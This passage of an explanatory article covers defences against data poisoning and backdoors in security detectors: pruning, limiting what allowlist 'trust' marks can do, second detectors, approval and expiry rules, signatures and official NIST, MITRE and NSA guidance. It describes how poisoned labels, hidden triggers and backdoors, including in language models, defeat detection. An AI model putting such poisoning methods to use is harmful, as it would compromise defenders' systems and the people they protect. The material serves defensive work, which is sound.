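A quick repair can also help when the defender has found only a little of the poison, because retraining on the remaining data would teach the model the backdoor again. Goel and colleagues tested one method that weakens the parameters most closely tied to the known poison. It removed an image backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned images had been identified. But it noticeably lowered overall accuracy, and it failed completely when the attacker had swapped labels between two classes.

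A common pruning method, described in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), disables the neurons that are least active on clean data, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. The researchers let it prune up to 95% of the neurons, as long as ordinary performance fell by no more than 2.5%. A detector could stay within that limit and still stop recognizing a rare malware family, so the defender should check each family in the protected set after pruning.

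A company that prunes a model and then keeps training it on the same feeds runs the risk that Min and colleagues demonstrated, because a few dozen new poisoned records might restore the backdoor. If it can't retrain from clean data, it should freeze the pruned model until it finds out how the poison got in.

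## Limiting what a "trusted" label can do

Screening, testing and repair all depend on somebody finding the poison, and sometimes nobody will. NIST (2025) cites theoretical work on backdoors that no test could detect, though nobody had shown that they were practical. A defender can still reduce the harm by limiting what a "trusted" or "benign" mark can do. This approach, called containment, works even if nobody discovers that a mark is false.

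### Three ways to use a trust mark

Suppose a gateway gives each connection a risk score from 0 to 100. It blocks connections that score 80 or more, and it allows those that score from 50 to 79 but alerts an analyst. A hacker has put the address 203.0.113.7 on the allowlist. The gateway could skip all checks for trusted addresses, take 15 points off their scores, or run every check and only move their alerts to the end of the analyst's queue. The table shows what happens to three attacks from that address.

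| Attack's normal score | Without a trust mark | Trust skips all checks | Trust takes off 15 points | Trust changes only the order of review |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Alert | Accepted, no alert | Accepted, no alert | Alert, at the end of the queue |
| 85 | Blocked | Accepted, no alert | Alert | Blocked |
| 99 | Blocked | Accepted, no alert | Blocked | Blocked |

Skipping all checks on anything labeled "trusted" is the simplest and fastest design, but a hacker who gets that label doesn't need to disguise the attack. It also leaves the defender with no scores or alerts to review afterward.

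A single deduction helps the hacker only with attacks that score close to a threshold, but several deductions can add up. If the address gets 15 points off for being on the allowlist, 15 for a good reputation and 15 for popularity, an attack that scores 99 drops to 54 and gets through. One false record may cause all three deductions, so the gateway should cap the total.

If a "trusted" label only moves an alert to the end of the review queue, it delays the hacker's detection but doesn't prevent it, as long as analysts get through the whole queue. If 250 alerts arrive each day and analysts can handle only 200, they may never review the trusted ones, and the label in effect exempts those alerts from review. Analysts can avoid this by reviewing a random sample of trusted alerts. Checking one in ten gives them an 88% chance of seeing at least one of 20 alerts from the same intruder, but only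 a 10% chance of catching an attack that causes a single alert.

Some exemptions are necessary. A company's own vulnerability scanner probes other machines all day, which would keep setting off the port-scanning alarm without an exemption. But the exemption can be limited to that alarm and to the machines the scanner is supposed to test. A hacker who gets the address 203.0.113.7 recorded as the scanner's can then probe those machines unnoticed, but will still set off an alarm by guessing passwords.

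### A second detector behind the first

The same principle applies to a classifier's "benign" verdict. In experiments by Severi and colleagues, a poisoned classifier missed about 97% of malware that carried the trigger. Suppose a company also runs a behaviour monitor, which watches running programs and stops any that act suspiciously, such as by encrypting hundreds of files. If the monitor catches 60% of the malware that reaches it, then out of 1,000 pieces of malware with the trigger, 970 would get past the classifier and 388 would get past both, a combined miss rate of about 39%.

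If the company saves computing time by not monitoring programs that the classifier has labeled benign, all 970 get through, and the miss rate is 97%.

Even 39% is a serious failure. The monitor also acts only after the malware has started running, so some of the 582 pieces it catches may already have done damage.

The calculation assumes that the two detectors fail independently, but overlap between their mistakes makes little difference in this example. If the monitor catches 60% of all marked malware, the combined miss rate must be between 37% and 40%, because the classifier catches only 30 of the 1,000 pieces. The greater danger is that the poisoning also lowers the monitor's catch rate. If both detectors learned from the same corrupted feed and the monitor catches only 10%, the combined miss rate is 87%.

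Depending on the kind of poison, an attack on one detector can also affect others. A hidden marker in a file's contents has no effect on a monitor that looks only at behaviour, but a false label can mislead any detector that trains on it, whatever that detector measures. A monitor can also learn a classifier's mistakes if it learns normal behaviour from programs the classifier has accepted. If both consult the same allowlist, one false entry can defeat them both.

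NIST warns of a similar problem with language models, where a system that screens a model's inputs and outputs may fail in the same cases as the model itself. To counter evasion, MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends combining models that differ in design, training procedure, features or type. Against poisoning, separate data sources matter more, because very different models can learn the same false label. A defender can check whether two detectors share a source by using the record of who can write to each one. The 60% should also be measured on malware that got past the poisoned classifier, or at least on malware with a trigger the defender has planted in a copy of the classifier.

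### Rules for changing what is trusted

A defender can also make false trust marks harder to create and easier to remove. The table shows how four common rules affect the main attacks.

| Attack | Approval by a second person | Expiry date | Waiting period before training | Signatures and checksums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder uses a stolen analyst account to add an allowlist entry | Stops it, if the second person checks the evidence | Limits how long it lasts | No effect | No effect, if the account can sign |
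| An intruder changes labels in the stored training table | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reveal it |
| An attacker uploads new malware that no antivirus engine flags yet | No effect | No effect | Often stops it | No effect |
| Spammers vote "not spam" from hijacked accounts | No effect | Limits it, if votes lapse | Helps if the provider finds the accounts in time | No effect |
| An attacker buys a trusted supplier's expired domain | No effect | Ends it at renewal, if someone checks the owner | No effect | No effect |
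| An attacker replaces images in a public dataset | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reveal it, if the publisher recorded the originals |
| An attacker uploads harmless files with a hidden marker | No effect | No effect | Little effect | No effect |

None of the four does much about the marked files in the last row, because their labels are correct and nobody has tampered with them. This is one reason to have a second detector that doesn't depend on the same data.

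If a second person has to approve each allowlist entry, that person needs evidence that didn't come with the request, because two people who rely on the same false threat report will both approve the entry. The rule must also cover scripts that import entries in bulk, or an attacker will use the script. For actions by AI agents, the advice in MITRE ATLAS is to match the amount of approval to the consequences, with approvers from several organisations for the most serious. An allowlist could work the same way, with less scrutiny for a newsletter that skips the spam filter than for an address that skips malware scanning.

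Recording why each entry was marked as trusted makes it much faster to clean up after an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. If each entry names the report or request behind it, a defender who discovers that a report was false can find every entry that relied on it.

If a trusted list has 1,200 entries that each expire after 90 days, somebody has to review about 13 a day, and may soon start renewing them without looking. If entries last a year, that falls to about three a day, but a false entry can stay on the list for a year. A company can make the few entries that let traffic skip important checks expire sooner than the rest. It can also let entries that no traffic has used expire without a review.

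If a company holds new files for 30 days before training on them, antivirus engines have time to detect malware they missed on the first day. The company then has to fetch the verdicts again, because its stored labels still reflect the old ones.

*AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the NSA and five other government agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, gives similar advice for sites that anyone can edit. It suggests that they copy their pages in a random order, or freeze edits until somebody has reviewed them, before releasing a snapshot. The guide cites an estimate that well-timed edits could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. It also acknowledges that reviewers will miss edits that look valid to a person but affect a model.

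A checksum is a short code that software calculates from a file. Security engineers use a kind called a cryptographic hash, which makes it impractical to alter the file without changing the code. An intruder who can replace both the file and the stored hash can still hide the change. A digital signature prevents this by tying the hash to a secret key, which the intruder would also have to steal.

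The six agencies recommend signing the original data, having each person sign their changes, and keeping a signed record of changes that people can add to but not rewrite. Software should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the company should abort the run and audit the whole database.

A signature shows who supplied the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the data is true. If an antivirus company copies a false verdict from a competitor into its own list and signs the list, the signature is still valid. The NSA gives the same warning about content credentials, which are signed records of where a picture or other file came from and how it was edited.

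Hash checks can also remove a lot of legitimate data. The agencies tell anyone who downloads a public dataset to discard every item that fails the check. Carlini and colleagues' findings on LAION-400M suggest that this could remove nearly half the images, and presumably almost all of those had changed for innocent reasons.

**Logging.** A gateway that skips checks for trusted traffic may also skip detailed logging. If an allowlist entry then turns out to be false, the defender has no log to search and can't trace the attack or rescan what got through. No trusted label should be able to turn logging off, and the people who can edit the allowlist shouldn't be able to delete the log. For AI agents, the catalogue recommends recording the intermediate steps, the data the agent used and the tools it called.

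### What official guidance asks for

None of the official guidance described here is binding. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the six agencies, "encouraged" defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The six agencies issued the advice "as is", with no warranty. NIST describes its guide as "voluntary guidance", and MITRE's catalogues are reference works.

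A customer or regulator could make parts of the advice compulsory. The agencies suggest that buyers strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Covering only "known" compromised data makes the certificate much weaker, because a supplier who has never looked for poisoned data can honestly sign it.

NIST's guide mainly describes attacks and defences. For targeted poisoning, it suggests access controls, data cleaning and records of where data came from, but it also cites a proof that complete protection is impossible against some attacks on a subgroup of inputs. NIST calls the design of defences an "inherently ad hoc and fallible process", and adds that researchers' results often can't be compared because there are no reliable benchmarks. The guide deliberately leaves open how an organisation should decide whether to use an AI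 system given these risks.

The NIST report's most useful advice on containment is in the chapter on language models. Because current defences against prompt injection are incomplete, NIST suggests designing systems on the assumption that the model can and will produce malicious output. The same assumption makes sense for a malware classifier that trains on files from strangers.

The July 2026 version of MITRE ATLAS rates training data poisoning as "Realized", meaning that attackers have used it in real incidents. The defences it lists include cleaning the training data, testing models for triggers, verifying checksums and keeping a full history of each dataset. For assistant memory, they include keeping known good versions and rolling back suspicious records.

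MITRE's other catalogue, D3FEND, offers less help. It links attacks to defences through the files, records and other digital objects they involve, but it does not yet list any such objects for its entry on poisoning security monitoring or for *Poison Training Data*.

None of these documents reports a test of whether organisations that follow the advice suffer fewer successful attacks. Researchers have tested some individual defences, such as data cleaning and, in Motwani's work, enforced source labels in an assistant's memory. The case for second approvers, expiry dates and waiting periods rests on reasoning rather than tests.

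Some of the agencies' advice also fits poorly with what researchers have measured:

- The agencies say that slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from ordinary changes in the data, and abrupt ones from an attack. But the "Boiling Frog" attack was gradual by design, and a good backdoor hardly changes ordinary performance at all. A defender who follows this advice could mistake slow poisoning for harmless drift.
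- The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poison, if there are only a few poisoned examples. But Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean text did little to weaken a backdoor in a language model.

A company can test its rules with a drill. Someone on the security team could request an allowlist entry for a harmless test address, giving a made-up reason, and record whether the second person approves it. If the entry is approved, the team can send simulated attacks from that address, count how many the other checks stop, and measure how long it takes for someone to question the entry. MITRE ATLAS recommends repeated exercises of this general kind that cover permissions and the way people work as well as the model, and recommends turning any failure into a permanent test.

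### Choosing where to accept the cost

Checking trusted traffic creates false alarms. Suppose a company receives a million connections a day from trusted addresses, and the checks wrongly flag 0.01% of them. An analyst who spent five minutes reviewing each of those 100 extra alerts would need more than eight hours a day, a full workday.

If an intrusion through a false trust mark would cost $2.5 million and the reviews would prevent 60% of such intrusions, the reviews would save an average of $1.5 million for each intrusion the company would otherwise face. If the analyst costs $150,000 a year, the reviews pay for themselves when the company would otherwise expect more than one such intrusion every ten years. Few companies could estimate that rate confidently, because few poisoning attacks are publicly known. Reviewing one alert in ten costs a tenth as much and still works fairly well against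 an intruder who causes many alerts.

Waiting before training makes a detector slower to learn about new threats. One remedy is to delay only the "benign" labels and use "malicious" ones at once. But the detector would then train on this month's malware and none of this month's harmless software, so it could learn to treat signs of a recent release, such as a new version of a programming tool, as evidence of malware. Adding recent files obtained directly from developers the company has verified should help. Using "malicious" labels at once also lets attackers who want safe files blocked, like those who doctored printer files in 2013, work faster. A new warning should therefore quarantine a file, so that staff can restore it, instead of deleting it.

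The rules should be strictest where a mistake is hardest to undo. A "trusted" label alone should not be enough to install software, log in as an administrator or send money, and an hour's delay in any of these is usually tolerable. For ordinary e-mail, a good history may be a reasonable basis for a lower risk score. Blocking a hospital device by mistake could harm a patient, so the hospital might allow the device's traffic, but only to the two or three servers it needs. A false label on that device then gives an intruder little access, and the restriction causes no extra alerts as long as the list of servers is correct.

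*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, concludes that no single layer of defence reliably prevents poisoning. It advises organisations to assume that some attacks will succeed and to plan how to work when they can't trust a system's output. For a detector, that includes being able to suspend every trust mark from one source at short notice. A company should test this before an attack to find out which suppliers and programs would stop working.
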